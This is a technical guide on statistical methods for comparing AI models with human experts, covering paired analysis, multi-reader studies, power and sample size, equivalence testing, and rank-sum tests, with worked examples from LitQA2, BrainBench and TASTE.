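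This means summing the deviations from *d̄* within each cluster, squaring each sum, adding the squares, taking the square root of the result and dividing by the number of questions.

Pairing may help less when comparing models with experts than when comparing models with each other. On BrainBench, the test of predicting neuroscience results described earlier, question difficulty correlated at 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between models and experts. If both sides have equal standard errors, pairing halves the standard error of the difference at a correlation of 0.75, but reduces it by only 8% at 0.15.

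In the invented example, the model's average was ten percentage points above the experts' average. The paired standard error across the ten questions is 12.2 points, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions but treats the five experts as the only ones of interest. The standard error of 5.5 points calculated earlier accounts for the choice of experts but not of questions. Either one alone understates the uncertainty of a claim about how experts in general would compare with the model on genetics and pharmacology questions in general.

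If experts answered different subsets of the questions, researchers can pair by person instead. They subtract the model's score on each expert's questions from that expert's score, which gives one difference per expert. An expert who got easy questions then does not look unusually good, because the model will usually score higher on those questions too.

### Fixed and random people and questions

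In statistics, people or questions are "fixed" if the conclusion is only about the ones in the study, and "random" if they represent a larger population. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that language researchers often treated their words as fixed but then drew conclusions about the language as a whole. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from an earlier paper by Coleman.

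Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher picks some of each at random and happens to draw nouns that are easier than the verbs. The researcher tests many people on these words and finds, with high statistical significance, that people spell nouns better. Another researcher happens to draw easier verbs and finds the opposite. Recruiting more people would make both researchers more confident in their wrong conclusions, because the words would stay the same.

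In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which people respond to words. They found that tests that account for chance variation among only the people or only the words can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended, which is a rate of at least 50% for a test with a 5% threshold.

Ball and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested GPT-4 in 2024. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in random 20-word lists made up of the words "mango" and "peach". It was right on 48.2% of 500 lists, with a usual margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. But accuracy fell to 29.6% when they replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and rose to 76.2% when they reworded the request. The margin of error accounted only for which lists were sampled, so it was a lower limit on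 the uncertainty about GPT-4's ability to count.

According to lecture slides by Schuurman (2011), the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers replied to Clark that the problem is much smaller when researchers carefully match the items in each condition. Comparisons with experts usually go further than matching, since the model and the experts answer the same questions. A difficult set of questions therefore tends to lower both scores, whereas the easy words in the spelling example helped only one side.

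This does not fully remove the problem, because some questions favour the model and others favour the experts. The low correlation on BrainBench suggests that such questions can be common. Treating the questions as fixed is reasonable for a claim about one test, such as a licensing exam. For a claim about a whole field, the analysis should treat both people and questions as random.

### Multi-reader, multi-case studies

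Radiologists have well-developed methods for this because they often need to know whether one type of scan leads to better diagnoses than another. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several doctors ("readers") interpret scans from many patients ("cases"). *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical study with 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 patients who have the disease, and a similar number who do not. As of 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration required this design to evaluate imaging products before they went on sale, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*.

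Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the Obuchowski–Rockette method, one of the most widely used ways to analyse such studies. It begins by summarising each reader's performance with each type of scan in one number. This is often the chance that the reader gives a higher disease rating to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. The method then treats this number as a sum:

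performance<sub>ij</sub> = μ + τ<sub>i</sub> + *R*<sub>j</sub> + (τ*R*)<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

The terms are the overall average (μ), the effect of scan type *i* (τ), the ability of reader *j* (*R*), any extra advantage that reader *j* gets from scan type *i* (τ*R*), and the remaining error (ε). The errors are correlated because all the readers saw the same patients. If the sample happened to contain many obvious tumours, everyone's score would be too high. Researchers can estimate these correlations by leaving out one patient at a time and measuring how the readers' scores change together.

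For one type of scan, the variance of the average score of *J* readers is

(*V*<sub>readers</sub> + *V*<sub>error</sub> + (*J* − 1) × *C*) ÷ *J*,

where *V*<sub>readers</sub> is the variance in readers' true performance, *V*<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the errors, and *C* is the covariance between two readers' errors. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches *C*, which only more cases can reduce. Similarly, adding cases does not reduce *V*<sub>readers</sub> ÷ *J*, the part that comes from testing only a few readers.

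Hillis and Schartz describe three ways to run the analysis, each of which supports a different conclusion.

| Treated as random | The conclusion applies to |
|---|---|
| Readers and cases | Similar readers and similar patients |
| Cases only | The readers in the study and similar patients |
| Readers only | Similar readers and the patients in the study |

They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about both populations. They also ask researchers to state which populations their conclusion covers, and note that many don't. The result of a rank-sum test on readers' scores (explained in a later section) applies only to similar readers interpreting the study's own cases.

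A study with many cases can still have too few readers to support firm conclusions. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) analyses a trial with 28,204 cases but only 27 readers, and warns that conclusions are harder to draw than the number of cases suggests. *Docs are ROCs* (2020), a paper on comparing doctors with AI, points out that when researchers pool readers' rates of correct diagnosis, the confidence intervals almost always reflect the number of cases but not the number of readers. In one planning example from Hillis and Schartz, five readers would need 213 cases to have a good chance of detecting a given difference, but three readers would not be enough even with 2,000 cases.

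The standard radiology design, in which each radiologist interprets both types of scan, needs some adaptation for AI models because the model's answers don't come from the readers. Researchers can instead subtract the model's score from each reader's score on the same cases, then analyse these differences while allowing for random variation among both readers and cases.

Readers may not have time to interpret every case. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) compared a model with four people who each read a separate set of 160 cases, or 640 in total. This "split-plot" design covers more cases for the same effort, but the conclusion about human readers still depends on four people.

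### The LitQA2 comparison

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, compared biologists with PaperQA2, a system that uses language models to search and read scientific papers. The test, LitQA2, had 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. Both sides could choose "insufficient information" instead of answering.

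The nine human participants had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. They had about a week to answer their questions and could use any online tools except AI, though the researchers could not enforce this. They received $3–12 per question, depending on performance. PaperQA2 answered all 248 questions in each of three runs.

The table shows each side's mean and standard deviation, along with 95% confidence intervals calculated from these figures.

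| | PaperQA2, 3 runs | Experts, 9 people | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85.2% ± 1.1 | 73.8% ± 9.6 | +11.4 points | +4.0 to +18.8 |
| Accuracy | 66.0% ± 1.2 | 67.7% ± 11.9 | −1.7 points | −10.9 to +7.5 |

For precision, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.1² ÷ 3 + 9.6² ÷ 9) ≈ 3.26 points.

Skarlinski and colleagues counted each expert as one observation, so their test does not treat every human answer as independent. Dividing the difference in precision (11.4) by its standard error (3.26) gives *t* ≈ 3.49, which matches the published result. The published p-value of 0.0036 is one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still strong evidence that PaperQA2 had higher precision than the experts.

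The PaperQA2 paper reports that the system's accuracy "did not differ significantly from humans". This result is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with PaperQA2 being about 11 points worse than the experts or 7.5 points better. To claim equal accuracy, the researchers would have needed to choose an equivalence margin in advance and show that the difference was smaller than that margin.

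The two standard deviations also measure different things. PaperQA2's measures how much randomness in its answers changed its score across three runs, while the experts' measures how much scores varied among nine people. Neither properly measures how much the scores depend on which questions happened to be chosen, and the model's leaves this out completely because all three runs used the same questions.

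The precision result still holds after a rough allowance for the choice of questions. PaperQA2 answered about 194 questions per run, so its precision has a standard error of about √(0.852 × 0.148 ÷ 194), or 2.5 points, from the questions alone. Including this raises the standard error of the difference from 3.3 to about 4.1 points and lowers *t* to about 2.8. The allowance is probably too large, because it ignores any tendency for the same questions to be hard for both PaperQA2 and the human experts.

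The standard deviation of the experts' scores partly reflects luck in which questions each expert got. The nine experts gave 266 answers to the 248 questions, or about 30 answers each, so their question sets barely overlapped. Even if all nine had been equally able, their accuracy scores would have had a standard deviation of about √(0.677 × 0.323 ÷ 30), or 8.5 percentage points. The observed value was 11.9, which suggests their true abilities had a standard deviation of about √(11.9² − 8.5²), or 8 points. This corresponds to a within-person correlation of about 0.03, although nine people are too few for a reliable estimate.

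PaperQA2's lead in precision also depended on how often each side declined to answer. PaperQA2 selected "insufficient information" 22% of the time, while the published averages imply that the experts left only about 8% of questions unanswered. PaperQA2 was right on 66% of all questions and wrong on about 11%, compared with 68% and 24% for the experts. Making about half as many errors is an advantage for a research tool. But the experts earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so they had good reason to guess. A penalty for wrong answers might have raised their precision.

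People's answers can become linked through a shared source, as happened in a later round of testing. Several experts scored above 90% on questions for which the earlier average was 66.3%. Skarlinski and colleagues found that websites had copied some of the questions from the public code-sharing site GitHub, so a Google search could find the answers. They excluded that round's answers to those older questions. Otherwise, several high scores with the same cause would have looked like independent evidence of expertise.

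### Mixed-effects models and resampling

A mixed-effects model can account for random variation among people and among questions at the same time. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that older methods such as analysis of variance could handle only one random factor at a time, so researchers used to run separate analyses for people and items. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of doctors using AI, used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for its overall measure of performance and mixed-effects models for accuracy.

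For a comparison with experts, the equation could be

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α + β*M* + *u*<sub>person</sub> + *v*<sub>question</sub> + *w*<sub>question</sub>*M*,

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and *M* is 1 for the AI model and 0 for an expert. The average advantage of the AI model is β. The *u* term is an expert's ability compared with the average expert, and it is zero for the AI model. The *v* term describes how easy a question is, and *w* describes how much more than usual it favours the AI model.

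For example, suppose α and β are both 0.4. An average expert has a 60% chance of answering an average question correctly, and the AI model has a 69% chance. An above-average expert (*u* = 0.5) facing a hard question (*v* = −1) has a total of 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1, which corresponds to a 48% chance.

Software estimates α, β and how much *u*, *v* and *w* vary. This works even if experts answered different numbers of questions, provided their question sets overlap enough to separate the experts' ability from the questions' difficulty. Leaving out *w* assumes that the AI model has the same advantage on every question, which usually makes the estimate of β look more precise than it is.

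Resampling takes more computation but needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. If every expert answered every question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Average the model's runs on each question.
2. Draw a new group of experts at random from the original group, allowing repeats, until it is the same size.
3. Draw a new set of questions in the same way.
4. Calculate the difference between the model and the experts, using only the chosen people and questions.
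5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

In the invented example, this procedure gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 11 if we treated all 50 expert answers and all 30 model answers as independent. The interval for the model's ten-point lead is therefore roughly −18 to +38 points. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software that resamples whole clusters, such as all the answers to one question.

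Many of these methods work poorly with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Miller's clustered intervals were also too narrow in small samples. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for simple right-or-wrong data. For small sets of clustered questions, they recommend Bayesian models, which combine the data with explicit starting assumptions about how much scores vary.

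Resampling also understates uncertainty when there are few experts. With five, the estimated variance due to the choice of experts is about a fifth too small. If researchers cannot recruit more experts, they can treat the five as fixed and claim only that the model did better or worse than those five.

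## Deciding the sample size and the margin in advance

Researchers should work out how many experts they need before they recruit anyone, because no analysis can make up for testing too few to support the study's claim. They should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter, especially if they hope to show that a model is as good as the experts.

### Trading experts against questions

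Suppose experts' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, roughly the spread estimated earlier for the nine biologists in the LitQA2 study. Each expert answers *k* questions drawn at random from a large pool, and the researchers treat the model's score as known exactly.

Experts' scores then vary because some experts are better than others, and because each answers only a limited number of questions. The standard deviation of their scores is approximately

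√(0.08² + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *k*).

With 20 questions each, the spread is √(0.0064 + 0.0120), or 13.6 points. With 100 questions each, it is 9.4 points. Asking five times as many questions reduces the spread by less than a third, because it doesn't reduce the differences in ability.

Forty experts answering 20 questions each give 800 answers, and the standard error of their average is 13.6 ÷ √40 ≈ 2.1 points. Ten experts answering 100 questions each give 1,000 answers but a less precise average, with a standard error of 3.0 points.

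The table shows how many experts a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference between the model and the average expert.

| Questions per expert | Standard deviation of scores | Experts needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4 points | 96 | 960 |
| 20 | 13.6 points | 58 | 1,160 |
| 50 | 10.6 points | 36 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 9.4 points | 28 | 2,800 |
| Unlimited | 8.0 points | 21 | – |

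The best choice depends on what experts cost. If an expert costs nothing to recruit, short tests for many people are cheapest. In practice, finding, screening and briefing a specialist takes time. If recruiting one expert costs *c* times as much as one answer, the cheapest number of questions per expert is about

√(*c* × 0.24 ÷ 0.0064).

If recruiting an expert costs as much as 20 answers, this gives 27 questions per expert, and the study needs about 48 experts. The total cost changes little around 27 questions, so anything from 20 to 40 would work.

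### How power works

The 80% in these calculations is the study's power, the probability of finding a significant difference if the true difference has a stated size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fall short by chance, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

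To detect 5 points, a study therefore needs a standard error of 5 ÷ 2.80 ≈ 1.79 points. With 20 questions per expert, that takes (13.6 ÷ 1.79)² ≈ 58 experts. The forty-expert study above would have a power of about 64%. The ten-expert study would have a power of about 39%, or closer to 33% after correcting for the small number of experts.

Low power also distorts the significant results. In the ten-expert study, a difference has to be at least 6.7 points to reach significance. If the true difference is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overestimate it.

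When the questions are the main source of uncertainty, researchers can use a formula that Miller gives for comparing two models on the same questions:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>² ÷ *K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>² ÷ *K*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of independent questions, δ is the difference to detect, and the two *z* values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the two sides varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure the randomness in each side's answers to the same question, and each *K* is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no randomness in the answers, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

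The same formula can be used to find the smallest difference that an existing test is likely to detect. For a test of 198 questions, Miller finds that asking each model every question ten times instead of once lowers this difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

A comparison with a fixed panel of experts may need more questions than a comparison between models. Suppose each side's average scores on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each question has enough answers that their randomness can be ignored. If the two sides' scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 262 questions. If the correlation is 0.15, as it is between models and experts on BrainBench, it takes about 445.

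The evalci library from Chandrahas calculates how many questions a study needs, either with a formula or by simulation. Its formula assumes independent observations. To detect a difference between 60% and 65%, a formula of this kind gives a sample size of about 1,470 answers from each side. Researchers who collected those answers from ten experts would have far less power than they expected, because answers from the same expert are not independent.

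### What the calculations leave out

The calculations for experts treat the model's score as known. If the model answers 400 questions and gets 65% right, its score has a standard error of 2.4 points. Combining this with the standard error of 1.8 points for 58 experts gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the difference, which would cut the power from 80% to about 39%. The loss is smaller if the same questions are hard for both the model and the experts.

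They also assume that each expert's questions are drawn from a large pool, so the luck of the draw varies between experts, unlike in a study where everyone answers the same 20 questions.

The 8-point spread in ability is a guess. If the true figure is 12 points, a study with 20 questions per expert needs 83 people instead of 58, and one with 100 questions per expert needs 53 instead of 28. This mistake matters more in designs with few experts. A pilot can improve the guess, but a pilot with five people gives only a rough estimate.

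A few smaller corrections also increase the sample size. The formula uses the normal distribution, which slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are small, so it is sensible to add two experts. Some participants will drop out or fail the attention checks. BrainBench excluded 31 of its 202 recruits, and at that rate a study would have to recruit 69 people to keep 58. A rank-sum test also needs groups that are not too small, because with very few participants it cannot produce a low p-value however large the difference, as the next section explains.

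### Why "no significant difference" does not mean parity

Suppose ten experts answer 100 questions each and average 60%, while the model scores 64%. The standard error is 3.0 points and the p-value is about 21%, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from the model being 3 points worse to 11 points better, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the two are level. Testing fewer experts would have made "no significant difference" more likely. The LitQA2 accuracy comparison left a similarly wide range.

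Kaplan measures whether a model's behaviour changes after further training. For any study that reports no change, Kaplan asks how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports that limit whenever the method detects nothing, and sets in advance the bounds within which two results count as equivalent.

For a comparison with experts, the bound is the equivalence margin, the largest difference that is still too small to matter. Researchers should set it according to the consequences of errors. A hospital might accept up to five extra wrong answers per hundred from a service that responds immediately. But the significance of a five-point difference depends on how well the experts score. A model that scores 90% makes twice as many errors as experts who score 95%. If experts score 22%, as on the virology test described earlier, five points is almost a quarter of their score.

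An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. It assumes that the difference is too large and asks whether the data rule that out. With a margin of 5 points, the steps are:

1. Calculate *d*, the model's score minus the experts' average, and its standard error.
2. Test the hypothesis that the model is worse by 5 points or more, using (*d* + 5) ÷ standard error.
3. Test the hypothesis that the model is better by 5 points or more, using (5 − *d*) ÷ standard error.
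4. Claim equivalence only if both one-sided p-values are below 5%.

Suppose the forty-expert study finds the model one point ahead. The two test statistics are 6 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 2.8 and 4 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.9, with p-values of about 0.4% and 3.5%. Both are below 5%, so the researchers can claim equivalence within 5 points. The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion because it runs from −2.6 to +4.6, entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level, which leaves 5% beyond each end.

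A non-inferiority test asks only whether the model is at most slightly worse, which is often what matters to someone who wants to use it:

1. Calculate *d* and its standard error as before.
2. Test the hypothesis that the model is worse by 5 points or more, using (*d* + 5) ÷ standard error.
3. If the one-sided p-value is below the level chosen in advance, here 5%, claim that the model is not worse by as much as 5 points.

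If the model is one point behind in the forty-expert study, the statistic is about 1.9 and the p-value is 3.5%, so the model passes. The test for replacing annotators described earlier works this way, with its allowance ε as the margin.

The table applies a 5-point margin to four possible results.

| Study | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, 100 questions each | +1 | −5.7 to +7.7 | −4.4 to +6.4 | Inconclusive |
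| 40 experts, 20 questions each | +1 | −3.3 to +5.3 | −2.6 to +4.6 | Equivalent |
| 40 experts, 20 questions each | +6 | +1.7 to +10.3 | +2.4 to +9.6 | Model better |
| 200 experts, 20 questions each | −3 | −4.9 to −1.1 | −4.6 to −1.4 | Model slightly worse, but equivalent within the margin |

The last row is not a contradiction. The model really is worse, by an amount that the researchers decided beforehand not to care about.

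With ten experts and a standard error of 3.0 points, the 90% interval extends 5.4 points on either side of the result. This is too wide to fit within a 5-point margin, so the study could not have shown equivalence even if the scores had been identical.

An equivalence test also needs its own sample-size calculation. If the true difference is zero, a study with 20 questions per expert needs about 63 experts for 80% power. If the model is truly 2 points better, the study needs about 126 experts, because the true difference is closer to the edge of the margin. A non-inferiority test needs about 46 experts if the true difference is zero.

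### TASTE and its 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how little a small test can settle. The study tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and the study recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

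The answer key uses one researcher's revised preference for each pair of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher reported strong confidence and the two scores differed by at least two points. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the key 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

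The standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92) ≈ 5.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70% (a Wilson interval is nearly the same). Baig and colleagues also report intervals of roughly ten points either side and warn that this makes it difficult to compare models. The data are consistent both with guessing and with performance close to the human estimate.

Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so these results do not show that any model's judgment is worse than guessing. They also give little evidence about whether newer models are improving. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, and Opus 4.5, released eight months earlier, scored 54%.

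A score of 60% is about 55 correct answers. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from half, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had been guessing independently, there would be about a one in two chance of at least one getting 55 or more right. Detecting a true accuracy of 60% against guessing with 80% power would take about 194 pairs, and estimating it to within 5 points would take about 370.

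Even these figures assume that the pairs are independent, but four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so 40 of the 92 pairs involve one of them. On the other 52, Fable 5 scored 62% and the human estimate fell to about 70%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 52 pairs.

### Where the human 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues estimated human performance from scores they already had, rather than having a group of researchers take the test. For each pair of proposals, they used the researchers who had scored the proposals but had not discussed them with the person behind the answer key. If the two proposals answered the same prompt, they checked whether these researchers preferred the one in the key. Otherwise, they drew one of these researchers' scores at random for each proposal and checked whether the one in the key had the higher score.

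Baig and colleagues left out seven pairs on which these scores were tied, so the human figure of 77% covers 85 pairs, while the models had to answer all 92. Giving the humans half credit for ties would lower their figure to about 75%. The rule for removing overused proposals affects the result more. When Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random instead of by their fixed rule, the human figure ranged from 70% to 82%.

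Chance in which pairs were chosen makes the 77% uncertain by about nine points either way. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap between humans and Fable 5 is about 4 to 30 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the same proposals and researchers appear repeatedly, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers in the key.

Baig and colleagues think their method slightly underestimates human agreement, because two people may use the 1-to-5 scale differently. Agreement was 83% on the pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. Other choices favour the humans. The team examined its filters for confidence and score gaps by checking how much they raised agreement among the same researchers, so part of that rise could be due to chance and would not recur in a new group.

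The conditions also differed, because the researchers whose scores produced the 77% had discussed them with a partner, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was only 53%. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a member of the team accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The member defended the design because a model can use extra reasoning time instead. Extra time is a reasonable way to let a model think more, but it doesn't supply a second opinion.

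### The plan written in advance

Researchers can avoid many of these ambiguities by writing a plan before they collect data and depositing a dated copy in a public registry. The plan should settle at least five things.

**The primary comparison** is the single result that will decide the study's main claim. The plan specifies the model version, its settings, the prompt, the score and the statistical test. In TASTE, Fable 5 scored 60% and Kimi K3 scored 59% when the prompt contained the researchers' marking guide. When the prompt also contained examples of researchers' judgments, Kimi K3 scored 66%. Baig and colleagues preferred the version without examples because the models seemed to be using the examples as crude shortcuts, but they gave this reason after seeing the models' answers. Specifying the prompt in advance would have removed any doubt about whether the results influenced the choice.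 Naming one comparison also limits the number of chances to find a difference by luck. Chandrahas points out that ranking nine models involves 36 comparisons between pairs. After correcting for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in one published ranking were not significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions.

The researchers should state in their plan whether the human standard the model has to beat is the average expert, a stated percentile or a panel, and how they will combine answers and treat ties. If they will estimate the human score indirectly, as in TASTE, they should also write down the procedure.

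The plan should state the rules for excluding people, questions and individual answers. These include what counts as failing an attention check, what happens to a question whose answer key turns out to be wrong, and how the study will score refusals and unfinished tests. Fable 5 refused some TASTE queries, and Baig and colleagues filled in the missing answers using a fixed sequence of rules, the last of which used another model's answer.

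If a study might claim equivalence or non-inferiority, its plan needs to state the margin and the reason for it. Once the results are in, researchers can always find a margin wide enough to support the claim. For example, if the interval for the difference runs from −11 to +7.5 points, they could claim equivalence within 12 points.

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of experts and analyse the data once. If there is no true difference, researchers who test after each of five equal batches of experts, and stop as soon as the p-value is below 5%, will report a false difference about 14% of the time. If early results would be valuable, the plan can schedule several tests and use a stricter threshold at each. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The plan should also say what happens if recruitment is slow, for example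 that the study will end on a given date with however many experts have finished.

The core of a plan for the earlier pharmacology example could be: "We will compare the model's mean accuracy over five runs on 1,000 questions with the mean accuracy of all eligible pharmacologists, who will each answer 20 of those questions, chosen at random. We will claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 5 percentage points of zero. We will stop when 70 eligible pharmacologists have finished or on 30 June, whichever comes first, and will not calculate any scores before then."

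Researchers can follow up a surprising result that they did not plan to test, but they need new data to do so. Kaplan first tested seven aspects of a model's behaviour and found the clearest changes in two. Because the choice of those two depended on the results, Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the answers to the new ones. Similarly, researchers who discover after a study that their model does especially well in toxicology can write a second plan and test the model on new toxicology questions.

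## Running and reading a rank-sum test

When every expert and every AI system has one overall score, researchers often compare the two groups with a rank-sum test. The test replaces the scores with their ranks, so an extremely high score counts only as the highest. Frank Wilcoxon described it in 1945, and Mann and Whitney published an equivalent form two years later, as Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non parametric path* recounts. Software may list it as the rank-sum, Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test.

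### A worked example

Suppose eight experts and five AI systems answer the same 100 questions. The table puts their scores in order.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 48 | 52 | 55 | 57 | 58 | 60 | 63 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 72 | 75 |
| Group | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert | AI | Expert | Expert | AI | Expert | AI | Expert | AI | AI |

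The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all 13 scores together, ignoring who got them.
2. Add up the systems' ranks: 5 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 13 = 48.
3. Subtract the lowest total that five scores could have, which is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The result, 33, is called *U*.
4. Divide *U* by the number of ways to pair a system with an expert, which is 5 × 8 = 40. The result is 0.825.

*U* is the number of these pairs in which the system scored higher. The system with 58 beat four experts, the one with 64 beat six, the one with 68 beat seven, and the top two beat all eight, so *U* is 33. A system picked at random from this study would therefore outscore a randomly picked expert 82.5% of the time, which is called the probability of superiority. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every system beat every expert.

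The null hypothesis is that the labels "expert" and "AI" have nothing to do with the scores. Under this hypothesis, all 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 scores belong to the AI systems are equally likely. The p-value is the share of these choices that give the systems a rank total of at least 48.

| Systems' rank total | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 48 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
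| Number of ways | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 42 |

The one-sided p-value is 42 ÷ 1,287 = 0.033, and the two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.065. With a 5% threshold, the result is significant only if the researchers had planned a one-sided test.

### Ties and larger groups

Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they would have taken up. Suppose the expert with 63 had scored 64, the same as one of the systems. Both would get a rank of 7.5. The systems' total would fall to 47.5 and *U* to 32.5, because the tied pair counts as half a win. The probability of superiority would be 0.81. We can still get the exact p-value by counting. With the tie, 46 of the 1,287 arrangements have a total of at least 47.5, so the one-sided p-value is 3.6%.

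Average ranks are usually the best way to handle ties in a comparison with experts, because a tie is evidence that the two sides perform alike. Dropping the two scores of 64 would raise the probability of superiority from 0.81 to 0.86, which exaggerates the systems' advantage. McGee (2018), in *Case for omitting tied observations in the two-sample t-test*, instead recommends leaving tied scores out, because this kept the rate of false positives close to the intended 5% in simulations comparing four methods.

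Counting every arrangement becomes impractical in larger studies, since two groups of 100 have more than 9 × 10⁵⁸ of them. Software then uses the normal distribution instead:

*z* = (*U* − *nm* ÷ 2) ÷ √(*nm*(*n* + *m* + 1) ÷ 12),

where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two groups. In the original example, *z* = (33 − 20) ÷ 6.83 = 1.90, and the two-sided p-value is 5.7%. Many programs first move *U* half a point towards the middle, because *U* changes in steps while the normal curve is smooth. This gives 6.7%, which is closer to the exact 6.5%.

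Ties also reduce how much *U* varies by chance. McGee gives a corrected variance for this:

variance = [*nm* ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1))] × [(*N*³ − *N*) ÷ 12 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*) ÷ 12],

where *N* is the total number of scores and *t* is the number of scores in each set of ties. One tied pair barely matters, since it lowers the variance from 46.67 to 46.54. But on a ten-question test there are only 11 possible scores, so there may be many large ties.

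*Assumptions and testing* (2015) discusses an earlier comparison of 11 statistics packages, which did not always give the same result for the same data, mainly because they handled ties differently. In the example data, 19 of the 24 values were identical. A very easy test, on which nearly everyone scores 100%, could produce similar data, and no software would make those data informative. For ordinary data, researchers should state which program they used and whether the p-value is exact.

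### What five hand-picked systems can represent

The p-value is calculated as if the five systems were a random sample from a larger population of systems, and the eight experts a random sample of experts. But researchers usually choose systems because they are famous, new or easy to access. They don't draw them at random from a list of all AI systems, and it isn't clear what such a list should include.

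The choice of systems can easily change the result. If the researchers had replaced the system that scored 58 with one that scored 70, *U* would have been 36 and the two-sided p-value 1.9% instead of 6.5%. Two versions of the same model provide less evidence than two systems from different developers, because they share most of their training and tend to score alike.

A more defensible claim is that these five systems, on average, outscore most experts of this kind. The systems are then fixed, and only the experts are a sample. The standard error of the probability of superiority falls from 0.12 to 0.08 because it no longer includes variation from the choice of systems. The rank-sum p-value doesn't test this narrower claim, and researchers interested in one particular system should compare it with the experts separately.

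### Which null hypothesis the test addresses

Textbooks give different accounts of what the rank-sum test tests. Fay and Proschan (2010) explain in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?* that the same p-value can be interpreted under several "perspectives", each with its own hypotheses and assumptions. Karch (2021) describes three of them in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, all of which assume that the scores are independent of one another.

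| Null hypothesis | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The two groups' scores have the same distribution, meaning the same average, spread and shape | Nothing |
| The two groups have the same median | If the medians are equal, the whole distributions are the same |
| The probability of superiority is 0.5 | If it is 0.5, the whole distributions are the same |

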